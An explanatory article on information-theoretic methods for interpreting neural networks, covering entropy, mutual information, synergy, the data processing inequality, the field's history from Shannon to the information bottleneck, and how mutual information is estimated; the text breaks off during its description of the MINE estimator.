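# Information-theoretic methods for interpreting the computations of neural networks

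## What does it mean to measure information inside a neural network?

Information-theoretic interpretability uses measures of information to study the inside of artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition and language models. Researchers record the activity of a network's parts over many inputs and calculate, in bits, how much an observer could learn from one part's activity about something such as the input, the correct answer or the network's own output. The basic measures come from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which deals with how much information a noisy communication line can carry.

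### Why the weights do not explain a decision

Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve to produce its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them gradually, over many examples, to reduce errors in the output. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) uses a very small network that identifies handwritten numerals. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of the image, a "hidden" layer of 20 neurons between input and output, and 10 output neurons, one for each numeral. The most active output neuron gives the answer.

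Anyone can print out that network's 15,880 connection weights, but the printout would not explain why the network classified a particular 4 as a 9. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that researchers can inspect every aspect of a trained network, and in that sense have a complete description of it, but that they knew nobody who felt able to grasp how the processing works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attribute the difficulty to training, in which engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

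One difficulty is that very different weights can compute the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives two reasons. First, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's outputs, and 20 neurons can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways. Second, with some activation functions, including the common ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero, the outputs also stay the same if everything that enters a neuron is doubled and everything that leaves it is halved.

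Weights also don't describe the inputs. A large weight on a corner pixel looks important, but if that pixel has the same value in every image, it adds a constant to the sum and cannot help tell a 4 from a 9. A neuron also may not have a single meaning. Barez and colleagues explain that many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer.

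Information measures start from activations instead, and they take account of how often each input occurs.

### The measures

Suppose a researcher draws an input at random from a data set. Because the input is random, each neuron's activation is also random and has a probability distribution, even if the network itself is deterministic. All the measures below are averages over such draws. Logarithms are base 2, so the unit is the bit.

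**Entropy** is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0, and a choice among ten equally likely numerals has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits. Encoding the letters as 0, 10, 110 and 111 takes an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter, and no code can use fewer. In this sense, entropy is the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the value.

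**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x,y) log p(y|x)

It never exceeds H(Y). A particular observation may leave an observer less certain than before, but on average knowledge does not add to uncertainty.

**Mutual information** is the difference between the two, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

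I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is zero only when the variables are independent, and unlike a correlation coefficient, it captures every kind of statistical dependence, linear or nonlinear. It is also symmetric. A neuron carries as much information about the label as the label carries about the neuron, so mutual information alone does not show which influences the other.

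**Conditional mutual information** is what X adds about Y for someone who already knows a third variable, Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

A neuron that copies another may carry a lot of information about the label, but it adds none once the other neuron's state is known.

**Kullback-Leibler divergence** measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

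The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data that follow P with a code designed for Q. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often use it to compare a model's outputs before and after an intervention. Suppose a classifier gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", then gives 50% to each after an experimenter disables one neuron. The divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.531 bits. Reversing the order gives 0.737 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and researchers who report one need to state the order. Mutual information is the divergence of the joint distribution p(x,y) from p(x)p(y), the distribution that would hold if the two variables were independent.

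### A noisy neuron

Take a neuron that outputs only 1 or 0, and a set of images of which half contain a cat. The neuron's output matches the label "cat" or "no cat" for 90% of the images, and it errs equally often in both directions. Before looking at the neuron, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. If the neuron is on, the chance of a cat is 90%; if it is off, the chance is 10%. In either case the uncertainty that remains is the entropy of a 10-to-90 choice:

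H(0.1) = −(0.1 log 0.1 + 0.9 log 0.9) = 0.469 bits

The neuron therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the label.

A neuron that is right 90% of the time carries 0.531 bits, which is less than many people expect. Shannon explained the discrepancy using a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. The line transmits 919 bits a second, not the 990 left after subtracting the ten errors, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. That uncertainty reduces the rate by 0.081 bits per digit. A line that delivers pure noise still gets half of its digits right, but it transmits no information because the receiver could do equally well by guessing. A neuron that is wrong 90% of the time also carries 0.531 bits, because an observer can simply reverse its output.

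One also cannot add these figures across neurons. The sum for two such neurons is 1.062 bits, but they can carry at most 1 bit about the label, which is its entropy. If their errors are independent, they carry 0.742 bits together, because much of the information in the second neuron is already in the first. This overlap is called redundancy.

### Two bits and their exclusive-or

The reverse can also happen. Let A and B be two independent fair coin tosses, each written as 0 or 1, and let the target Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the tosses differ and 0 when they agree. Four cases are equally likely:

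| A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether A is 0 or 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(A;Y) = 0. By the same reasoning, I(B;Y) = 0. But the two tosses together determine Y, so the pair carries 1 bit about it. The conditional mutual information I(B;Y|A) is also 1 bit, because B determines Y once A is known. Information about Y that exists only in the combination of A and B is called synergy.

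The example matters because much practical work analyzes neurons one at a time. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), for instance, ranks the neurons in models of tabular data by the mutual information between each neuron's activations and the labels of a single concept. A high score is good evidence that the neuron and the concept are related, but a low score is much weaker evidence that they are unrelated, since A and B would both score zero.

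### The network as a channel

Shannon used mutual information to measure how much information about a channel's input reaches its output. A neural network can also be described as a channel. Hintze and Adami treat their digit classifier as two channels in sequence, one from the input X to the hidden layer T and one from T to the output, where X is the numeral in the picture rather than the picture itself. At the start of training the weights are random, so the output hardly depends on the numeral and the mutual information between them is close to zero. In a perfect classifier, it would equal the entropy of the numerals, which is 3.32 bits if all ten are equally common, and the hidden layer would need at least that much entropy.

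A deeper network is a longer chain. Each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it, and this is enough to prove the **data processing inequality**, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, wrote out for a network with hidden layers T₁, T₂ and so on, a correct label Y and an output Ŷ:

I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

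I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

Later layers can lose information about the input or the label but cannot gain any. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) adds that no layer can carry more information about the category label than the entropy of that label.

The raw pixels contain at least as much information about the numeral as any layer does, so a network cannot "extract" information in the sense of producing more of it. If a label is easier to read from a deep layer than from the pixels, the layers in between have changed the form of the information without adding any. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the retina as the classic biological example. The signals that leave the eye already contain the identity of the object in view, but a simple linear readout cannot recover it until later stages of the visual system have reworked them.

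The inequality applies to whole layers, not single neurons. If one layer holds A and B from the exclusive-or example, a neuron in the next layer can compute Y and so carry 1 bit about it, although no single neuron in the first layer carried any. The second layer as a whole still has no more information about Y than the first. The inequality also requires that each layer receive information about the input only through the layer before it. If a shortcut connection lets the input bypass a layer, later layers may contain information that the bypassed layer lacks.

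Because the inequality is a theorem, researchers can use it to check their measurements. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites mutual information estimates for VGG16, an image classifier whose layers form a simple chain. The estimates obey the inequality in all but one layer. The exception points to an estimation error, since a layer can't create information and researchers have to infer mutual information from a limited sample of activations.

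### Invariance, and what it costs

Relabeling either variable reversibly does not change their mutual information. For any invertible functions f and g, I(X;Y) = I(f(X);g(Y)). This is why the neuron that was always reversed carried as much information as the one that was not. It also resolves the difficulty with weights, since shuffling or rescaling a layer's neurons changes the weights but not the information. We can therefore compare networks with different weights or even different designs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose mutual information to describe whole layers partly for this reason.

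They also acknowledged the drawback that mutual information alone does not distinguish a simple deterministic rule from a very complicated one. Their test networks received 12 binary inputs, which make 4,096 equally likely patterns and 12 bits of entropy. Any layer that responds differently to each pattern carries all 12 bits about the input, whether it arranges the patterns neatly or scrambles them. They addressed this by adding a little noise, which makes inputs close to the boundary between two answers uncertain, so the shape of the boundary affects the mutual information.

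Mutual information ignores how hard a variable is to decode. For interpretation, this is probably the most serious limit of the basic measures, because the parts of a network that read a layer can't decode everything the layer contains. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing glasses that flip the image left to right. The person's visual system holds as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but the person still reaches to the wrong side. Similarly, a large I(T;Y) shows that some decoder could recover Y from the layer, but not that a simple decoder could or that the next layer does.

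### Present, used, combined

Mutual information can in principle establish whether information is statistically present in a layer, but whether the network uses that information is a causal question. Much confusion in the field comes from answering one of these questions with evidence for the other.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper about recognising the intentions of drones, defines the distinction formally. A representation encodes a property if their mutual information exceeds a positive threshold. The property is decodable if a readout from a stated family can predict it with an error below a stated tolerance. The classifier uses the property if forcing it to a different value changes the classifier's output. The paper proves that encoding does not imply decodability, and that decodability does not imply use. For example, the noisy neuron encodes 0.531 bits about the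 label, but no readout from that neuron alone can err less than 10% of the time, so the label is not decodable at a tolerance of 5%. If a neuron tracks the label perfectly but its outgoing weights are all zero, the label is decodable from that neuron, but the classifier does not use it.

Real systems show the same gap between what can be decoded and what is used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised it. In artificial networks, experimenters usually test for use by ablation, which means disabling or replacing a component and checking whether the output changes. But Hintze and Adami point out that disabling one of several neurons that hold the same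 information may change nothing, and that feeding noise through a neuron with no relevant information can still disrupt the output.

We can know which parts of a system matter without knowing how they work together. Hu and colleagues give the example of an experiment on mice that were preparing a movement during a delay. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which measuring one half alone would not have revealed. The exclusive-or is the simplest case of this problem in a neural network. Each of the two neurons alone carries zero information about the output, so measuring them separately would miss the computation.

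### Changing the network instead of measuring it

Researchers can also try to make a network simpler. Pruning removes weights, neurons or layers, and regularisation adds a penalty or noise during training to discourage complex solutions.

By the data processing inequality, if someone removes neurons from a layer and changes nothing before it, the remaining neurons can carry as much information about the label as the full layer did, but no more. The layers that follow can carry more information than before, because they now receive a different input. *TAPIOCA* (2026) estimated how much information each layer held about the correct answer in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Several layers showed a marked drop. When a pruning method called TALE removed the layers it had selected, the estimate for the next layer consistently went up. If those estimates are right,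 they are still consistent with the inequality, which compares layers within one network and does not compare a pruned network with the original.

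## Where did these methods come from?

Shannon's 1948 paper dealt with telegraphy and printed English, and it treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. People who studied the brain took from it the ideas of capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information, and redundancy, the part of a message that the regularities of its source determine. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, which is why a reader can often restore missing letters. *The Scientific Conceptualization of Information* (Aspray, 1985) describes how Shannon, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and a few others combined engineering, logic, physics and psychology into a single science of information during the Second World War and the decade after it.

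### The capacity of a synapse

In *The Limiting Information Capacity of a Neuronal Link*, MacKay and McCulloch (1952) calculated how much information could cross one synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Nerve cells fire brief, all-or-nothing impulses at least a millisecond apart. If all that matters is whether an impulse arrives in each millisecond, a synapse can carry at most 1,000 bits a second.

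The timing of an impulse can carry information too. The delay across a synapse varies by only about 0.05 milliseconds, so a receiver could in principle distinguish 20 arrival times between 1 and 2 milliseconds after the previous impulse. An impulse that selects one of 20 equally likely times carries log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. With an average gap of 1.5 milliseconds, the limit is about 2,900 bits a second. At 50 impulses a second, a more typical rate for a sensory nerve, the limit is still just under 500 bits a second.

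McCulloch had helped to introduce the binary model of the nervous system in 1943, but he and MacKay now concluded that efficiency gave no reason to prefer it. They did not claim that the brain used either code. Wall, Lettvin, McCulloch and colleagues later noted in *Factors Limiting the Maximum Impulse Transmitting Ability of an Afferent System* that estimates of maximum capacity had assumed 800 to 1,000 impulses a second, a rate that nerves almost never reach in nature. Capacity is also only an upper limit, so we can't use it to determine what information a nerve actually carries.

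### Perception as economical description

Attneave (1954) studied the signals that reach the senses in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*. He drew a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk against a white wall and divided the picture into 4,000 cells. Subjects who had not seen the picture went through the cells row by row, guessing the colour of each until they got it right. Random guessing would have produced about 4,000 errors, but six subjects made between 13 and 26. Attneave estimated from this that the picture contained between 34 and 156 bits, compared with 6,340 bits for a picture with independent cells and three equally likely colours.

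The errors occurred mostly at edges, especially where an edge changed direction, because people could predict uniform areas and straight lines from what they had already seen. Attneave also drew a recognisable sleeping cat by joining 38 points of sharp curvature with straight lines. He proposed that a major function of perception is to remove some of this redundancy and describe the world more compactly.

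Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, turned the idea into a hypothesis about nerve cells. He defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused:

redundancy = 1 − (rate of information / capacity)

In Barlow's hypothesis, each relay on the way from the senses to the brain recodes its messages to use fewer impulses on average, while losing little information. Common messages get few impulses and rare ones get many. His simplest example has two incoming fibres, A and B, and two outgoing fibres, X and Y. There are 24 ways to match the four possible inputs to the four possible outputs without losing information. Suppose both inputs are usually silent and B almost never fires without A. With some invented frequencies, the most economical code looks like this:

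| A fires | B fires | Times in 1,000 | X fires | Y fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 900 | no | no |
| yes | yes | 60 | no | yes |
| yes | no | 39 | yes | no |
| no | yes | 1 | yes | yes |

The incoming fibres carry 160 impulses and the outgoing fibres 101, yet anyone who knows the code can recover A and B exactly. X now fires only when A and B differ, so a rule meant only to save impulses has produced the exclusive-or. Barlow pointed out that nobody could adequately describe such a fibre by its response to either input alone.

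Barlow also speculated that, at the highest level, a handful of active neurons, or even one, might represent everything a person perceives at a given moment. Such a brain would be fairly easy to read neuron by neuron. Today's artificial networks have polysemantic neurons, so training does not reliably produce that arrangement. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow concluded that he had overemphasised compression and economising on neurons, but had been right about the importance of redundancy.

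### Infomax

Ralph Linsker of IBM arrived at a related principle through simulations. *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* (Linsker, 1988) describes layered networks that he had trained with a Hebb-type rule, which strengthens a connection when the two cells it joins tend to be active together. Although no one specified what the networks should detect, their cells came to respond to contrast and, in deeper layers, to edges at particular angles, much as cells in the early visual system of mammals do.

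Linsker studied what such a rule optimises and found that a suitable version maximises the variance of a linear cell's output. Under certain conditions, this also maximises the information the output carries about the input. He therefore proposed that every layer should develop so that its output preserves as much information about its input as possible, given the noise and the limits on what its cells can do. He called this principle "infomax".

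Linsker, in *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems*, worked out the mathematics for linear neurons with Gaussian noise, meaning noise that follows the bell curve. A single neuron of this kind computes a weighted sum of its inputs:

T = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + noise

If the inputs are Gaussian too, the quantity to maximise is

I(X;T) = ½ log₂ [V(T) / B]

where V(T) is the variance of the output and B is the variance of the noise. The formula is the difference between two entropies, that of the output and that of the noise alone. An output variance of 4 times the noise variance gives 1 bit, and 16 times gives 2 bits.

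Ever larger weights would drown out the noise, so the problem has no solution unless the weights are limited. Linsker required their squares to add up to 1. The neuron then learns the weighted sum along which its inputs vary most, which statisticians call the first principal component. For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the noise has a variance of 0.1. A neuron that reads only one pixel carries 1.73 bits about the pair. Weighting the two equally gives 2.12 bits, the most one neuron can carry, while taking the difference between them gives only 0.79 bits.

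The best role for a second neuron depends on the noise. If the first neuron adds the pixels and the second subtracts them, the two carry 2.92 bits together, compared with 2.60 if both add. If the noise variance rises to 10, repetition becomes more useful, and two neurons that both add carry 0.22 bits, compared with 0.13 for one that adds and one that subtracts. Barlow's principle favoured removing redundancy because he had assumed noiseless nerves, whereas infomax sometimes favours adding it.

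Linsker then made longer connections noisier than short ones. The best neurons now had the "centre-surround" pattern found in cells in the retina, in which light at the centre of a small region excites the cell and light around it inhibits the cell. When he fed a single neuron a signal that changed over time, it learned to weight recent values positively and somewhat older ones negatively, which made it sensitive to change.

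These results show that a general rule about information can produce recognisable feature detectors, at least in small linear models. Linsker (1990), in *Perceptual Neural Organization*, cautioned that workable learning rules for infomax do not prove that nature uses it. He also raised a problem with Attneave's comparison of perception to an engineer transmitting a picture. The engineer compresses the picture for someone who will reconstruct it, but the brain has no obvious need to reconstruct the scene, so it is unclear which details it can discard. Infomax preserves whatever varies most relative to the noise, which may have little to do with what an animal or a classifier needs.

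### Information that two modules share

Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton (1992) used a different criterion for what information to keep. In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, they trained small modules, each receiving input from a separate but related part of a scene, to produce outputs that agreed. The modules learned from this agreement instead of from correct answers supplied by a teacher.

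A random-dot stereogram is a pair of images, one for each eye, that look like random dots. The two images match except for small sideways shifts in the dots, which depend on the depth of the surface. Each module received a patch of the left image and the corresponding patch of the right. Neighbouring modules received different dots but usually from the same surface, so their inputs had depth in common.

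For modules with single outputs a and b, Becker and Hinton maximised

I = ½ log₂ [V(a + b) / V(a − b)]

If each output is the same Gaussian signal plus its own independent noise, then a − b contains only noise, and the formula equals the mutual information between the signal and the average of a and b. Agreement alone is not enough, because two modules that always output the same constant would agree perfectly, but their sum would not vary, so they would convey no information.

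The method worked on surfaces whose depth varied smoothly. Becker and Hinton (1991) report in *Learning spatially coherent properties of the visual world in connectionist networks* that once one layer had learned to represent depth, later layers learned to predict the depth of one region from the depths around it. Yuille, Smirnakis and Xu identified the underlying assumption as spatial coherence, which means that neighbouring parts of a scene share the property the network is meant to extract. This assumption fails at the edge of an object, where depth jumps, and Becker and Hinton added a population of competing neurons to the model that could represent such jumps.

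The shared-information objective is attractive for interpretation because the output has a clear meaning. Infomax would reward preserving the pattern of dots, but the shared-information objective discards it and keeps depth. However, the researchers had to choose inputs in which neighbouring patches shared depth, and the objective would have equally rewarded extracting any other property the patches had in common.

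### Limiting information to prevent overtraining

Other researchers of the period wanted networks to hold less information. A network with many weights can learn chance details of its training examples along with the general pattern, and then do badly on new examples. This is called overfitting. *Optimal Brain Damage* (LeCun, Denker and Solla, 1990) pruned the weights with the least estimated effect on the error. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1992) penalised large weights. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) penalised the number of bits needed to describe the weights.

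None of these methods directly limits what the activations reveal about an input. Deco, Finnoff and Zimmermann (1995) did that in *Unsupervised Mutual Information Criterion for Elimination of Overtraining in Supervised Multilayer Networks*. Their hidden activations were positive and added up to 1, so one could read them as the probabilities that an input belonged to each of several classes, which the network formed for itself. Training minimised

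prediction error + λ I(X;T)

where T is the class and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If every input gets the same probabilities, I(X;T) is zero and the penalty disappears. If the network sorts inputs into distinct classes with confidence, the penalty rises. A distinction between inputs is therefore worth making only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The authors applied the method to economic forecasting, sunspot records and synthetic data.

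Linsker maximised the quantity that Deco and his colleagues penalised, but they were solving different problems. Linsker's networks had no target, so there was no basis for separating useful information from useless information, and noise and limited weights already restricted how much the networks could keep. Deco's networks were trained to predict a target, and the prediction error ensured that they kept some useful information about it.

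### Kamimura's information controller

In *Information Controller to Maximize and Minimize Information*, Ryotaro Kamimura (1997) tried to maximise one kind of information in a network while minimising another. His method maximised "collective" information, which concerns the activity of the hidden neurons, and minimised "individual" information, which concerns the activity of single connections between the inputs and the hidden neurons. These goals are compatible because they apply to different parts of the network, and together they produced networks with few connections and few hidden neurons.

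Kamimura applied the controller to artificial languages that followed two rules from the study of syllables. Under the maximum onset principle, consonants between two vowels belong to the second syllable as far as the language permits. Under the sonority principle, sounds become more resonant towards the vowel at the centre of a syllable, which is why "plan" is a possible English word and "lpan" is not. He reported that the controller minimised individual information sufficiently while maximising collective information. The networks also overtrained less and generalised better, and he found their internal representations easy to interpret.

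This is an early case of a researcher explicitly using information measures to make a network readable. It is modest evidence because the languages were artificial and linguists already knew their rules, so recognising those rules in the network was easier than discovering an unknown rule in a large network would be. Two decades later, Kamimura was still pursuing the same aim in *Internal and collective interpretation for improving human interpretability of multi-layered neural networks* (2019), by collapsing deep networks into ones without hidden layers.

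### After 1999

Linsker, Becker and Hinton, Deco and Kamimura all used information as an objective for training. Later researchers also used it to examine networks that had learned by ordinary means. The main turns were these:

- **1999:** Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, in *The Information Bottleneck Method*, formalised the trade-off between discarding information about an input and keeping information about a target.
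- **2010:** Williams and Beer, in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate redundancy from synergy.
- **2015 to 2017:** Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the bottleneck to deep networks in theory, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then measured it layer by layer in small ones.
- **2018:** Saxe and colleagues, in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, disputed the claim that networks generally compress their inputs as they learn.
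- **2020:** Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used code length to measure how easily a probe can extract a property from a representation.
- **2025 to 2026:** Researchers applied information measures to large language models, including the layer-by-layer estimates in *TAPIOCA*.

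## How is mutual information estimated, and when do the estimates mislead?

Calculating mutual information requires probabilities, but researchers who study a trained network have only a sample of inputs and the activations each input produces, so they have to estimate the information from that sample. A more basic problem is that in most networks the true value of I(X;T), the information that a layer T holds about the input X, is either infinite or the same for almost every setting of the weights.

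### Deterministic networks

Most trained networks are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1 and a neuron outputs its tanh, a function that always increases with the input. Different inputs then give different activations, so anyone who knew the activation exactly could calculate the input to any number of digits. Each binary digit adds one bit and there is no limit to the number of digits, so the mutual information between input and activation is infinite. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that this holds even for narrow layers, because a few neurons can still encode the input in arbitrarily fine variations of their activations.

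If X is instead drawn at random from N distinct stored inputs, the information is finite. As long as every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input, and I(X;T) stays constant at log₂ N. For the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, that is 15.87 bits in every layer, both before and after training. Amjad and Geiger (2018) had already noticed the problem in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the result for tanh and similar activation functions, and for "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Ordinary ReLU can give two images exactly the same activations across a whole layer, so I(X;T) may fall below log₂ N.

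The same reasoning applies to the label. If every stored image produces different activations, the layer's activations determine the image and therefore its label. I(T;Y) is then about 3.32 bits for ten equally common digits, even if the network is untrained.

Published estimates nevertheless vary from layer to layer and during training. They vary because researchers round the activations or add noise to them, and so measure something other than I(X;T). Take four equally likely inputs, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and one neuron that outputs tanh(wx). A researcher sorts the activations into two bins, [0, 0.5) and [0.5, 1], and calculates the information between the input and the bin:

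| Weight w | Activations | Inputs in lower bin | Inputs in upper bin | Binned estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.29, 0.38 | 4 | 0 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.38, 0.54, 0.66 | 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 5 | 0.46, 0.76, 0.91, 0.96 | 1 | 3 | 0.811 bits | 2 bits |
| 20 | 0.964, 0.999, 1.000, 1.000 | 0 | 4 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

As the weight grows, the estimate rises and then falls, although the neuron never loses any information. Saxe and colleagues (2019), in the journal version of *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, argued that this kind of flattening explains much of the compression reported in earlier work, a dispute that a later section discusses. Goldfeld and colleagues used smaller and smaller bins to recalculate the curves for Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, which has 4,096 possible inputs, and the curves converged to the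 constant 12 bits that the theory requires.

Adding noise gives a finite value too, but that value depends on how much noise the researcher adds. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, the neuron in the table carries almost exactly 2 bits at w = 1 and about 0.7 at w = 20. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it carries about half a bit at w = 1 and 0.02 at w = 20.

Goldfeld and his colleagues trained and ran their network with noise in every hidden neuron, so that I(X;T) describes the network as it actually operates. On handwritten digits, a network without noise made 50 errors on average, one with noise of 0.1 made 51, and one with noise of 0.5 made 2,200. Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, trained networks without adding noise, but restricted how the weights could change so that their formula for the information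 would apply. They assumed a little noise only when calculating the information, and acknowledged that this choice is "inevitably somewhat arbitrary". Adding noise to the network itself is easier to defend, but the results then apply to the deterministic network only by analogy.

### Binning and undersampling

To estimate information by binning, a researcher divides each neuron's range into intervals, replaces every activation with the number of its interval, counts how often each combination occurs, and puts the frequencies into the formula:

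I(T;Y) ≈ Σ p̂(t,y) log [p̂(t,y) / (p̂(t) p̂(y))]

For a deterministic network, the binned estimate of I(X;T) equals the entropy of the binned layer, because the input determines the bin.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for a whole layer because the layer has so many possible states. A layer of 20 neurons, the size that Hintze and Adami used, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states even if each neuron is reduced to "on" or "off". A set of 60,000 digit images can produce fewer than 6% of them. Suppose the neurons switch on and off at random, independently of the digit. About 94% of the images will be alone in their state, and in the sample, each of those states appears to determine the label perfectly. The formula then gives about 3.27 bits out of a possible 3.32, although the true mutual information is zero.

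This is undersampling, and it usually inflates I(T;Y). A simple check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the calculation. Shuffling destroys any real relationship, so whatever information remains is an artefact. In the example, the shuffled labels would also give about 3.27 bits.

Hintze and Adami warn that errors of this kind can cause a search for important neurons to discard the wrong neuron. More data is of limited help because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ten neurons with ten levels each have ten billion possible states. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) puts the practical limit of traditional methods at roughly ten dimensions, counting both variables together.

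Binning takes little memory for a small layer but a lot for a language model. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 64 layers, each of which represents every token (a word or part of a word) by 5,120 numbers. A single text of 512 tokens produces about 168 million activations, and sorting them into 50 bins by the usual method would take 50 times as much memory as the activations themselves.

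### Distances between activations

Kernel density estimation avoids hard boundaries by placing a small Gaussian bump on each activation vector and treating the sum of the bumps as the layer's distribution. The entropy of such a sum has no exact formula, so researchers often use a bound. If hᵢ is the layer's activation vector for input i and σ is the width of the bumps, the bound on the information is

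I(X;T) ≤ −(1/N) Σᵢ log [(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)]

The right-hand side is zero when all the vectors coincide and log N when they are all far apart compared with σ. Between these extremes, the bound can be loose. For the tanh neuron at w = 20 with noise of 0.01, it gives 0.81 bits, compared with a true value of about 0.7. The researcher also has to choose the width σ, which plays the same role as bin size.

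Goldfeld and his colleagues know the width of the noise because they added it. They estimate the entropy of the sum by drawing random points from it, and proved that the error shrinks as 1/√n for n samples. However, the error bound grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For one of their curves, the theorem required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of about 0.8. They used 4 million after finding that more did not change the result.

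Nearest-neighbour methods use the distance from each point to the one closest to it. Where points are crowded, these distances are short and the entropy is low. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025), which applies the method to weights rather than activations, gives the formula for points with d coordinates. In slightly condensed form, it is

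H(T) ≈ (d/N) Σ log ζᵢ + log(N − 1) + log V + γ

where ζᵢ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and γ is about 0.577. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

Mutual information requires three entropies, and their errors need not cancel. The KSG method, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, reduces the problem by using the same distance for all three. For each point, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour when x and t count together, and then counts how many points lie within that distance in x alone (nₓ) and in t alone (nₜ):

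I(X;T) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(nₜ + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If x and t are closely related, few points are close in one variable but far apart in the other, so the counts are small and the estimate is high.

The KSG nearest-neighbour estimator works well in a few dimensions but not in many, where even the nearest neighbour is far away and the estimator averages over the fine structure it is supposed to measure. Kernel and nearest-neighbour methods also need the distances between all pairs of points, about 1.8 billion pairs for 60,000 images. For a deterministic network with continuous inputs, the mutual information is infinite, but KSG still returns a finite estimate without warning.

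Lan and Barner (2020), in *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning for Improving The Information Theoretic Interpretability*, objected more broadly to binning and kernel methods because they assume independent samples. They found that the activations for images of the same digit become more alike in later layers. But this similarity doesn't make the samples dependent. Test images drawn independently and passed through a fixed network produce independent activations, however tightly those activations cluster. The objection has more force for training images, because the weights depend on them.

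### Training a network to estimate information

MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, turns the problem into one of telling real pairs from false ones. A real pair consists of an input and the activations it produced, and a false pair combines an input with the activations from another, randomly chosen input. A second network, the critic, gives each pair a score f(x,t), and training adjusts the critic to maximise

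average of f over real pairs − log (average of exp f over false pairs)

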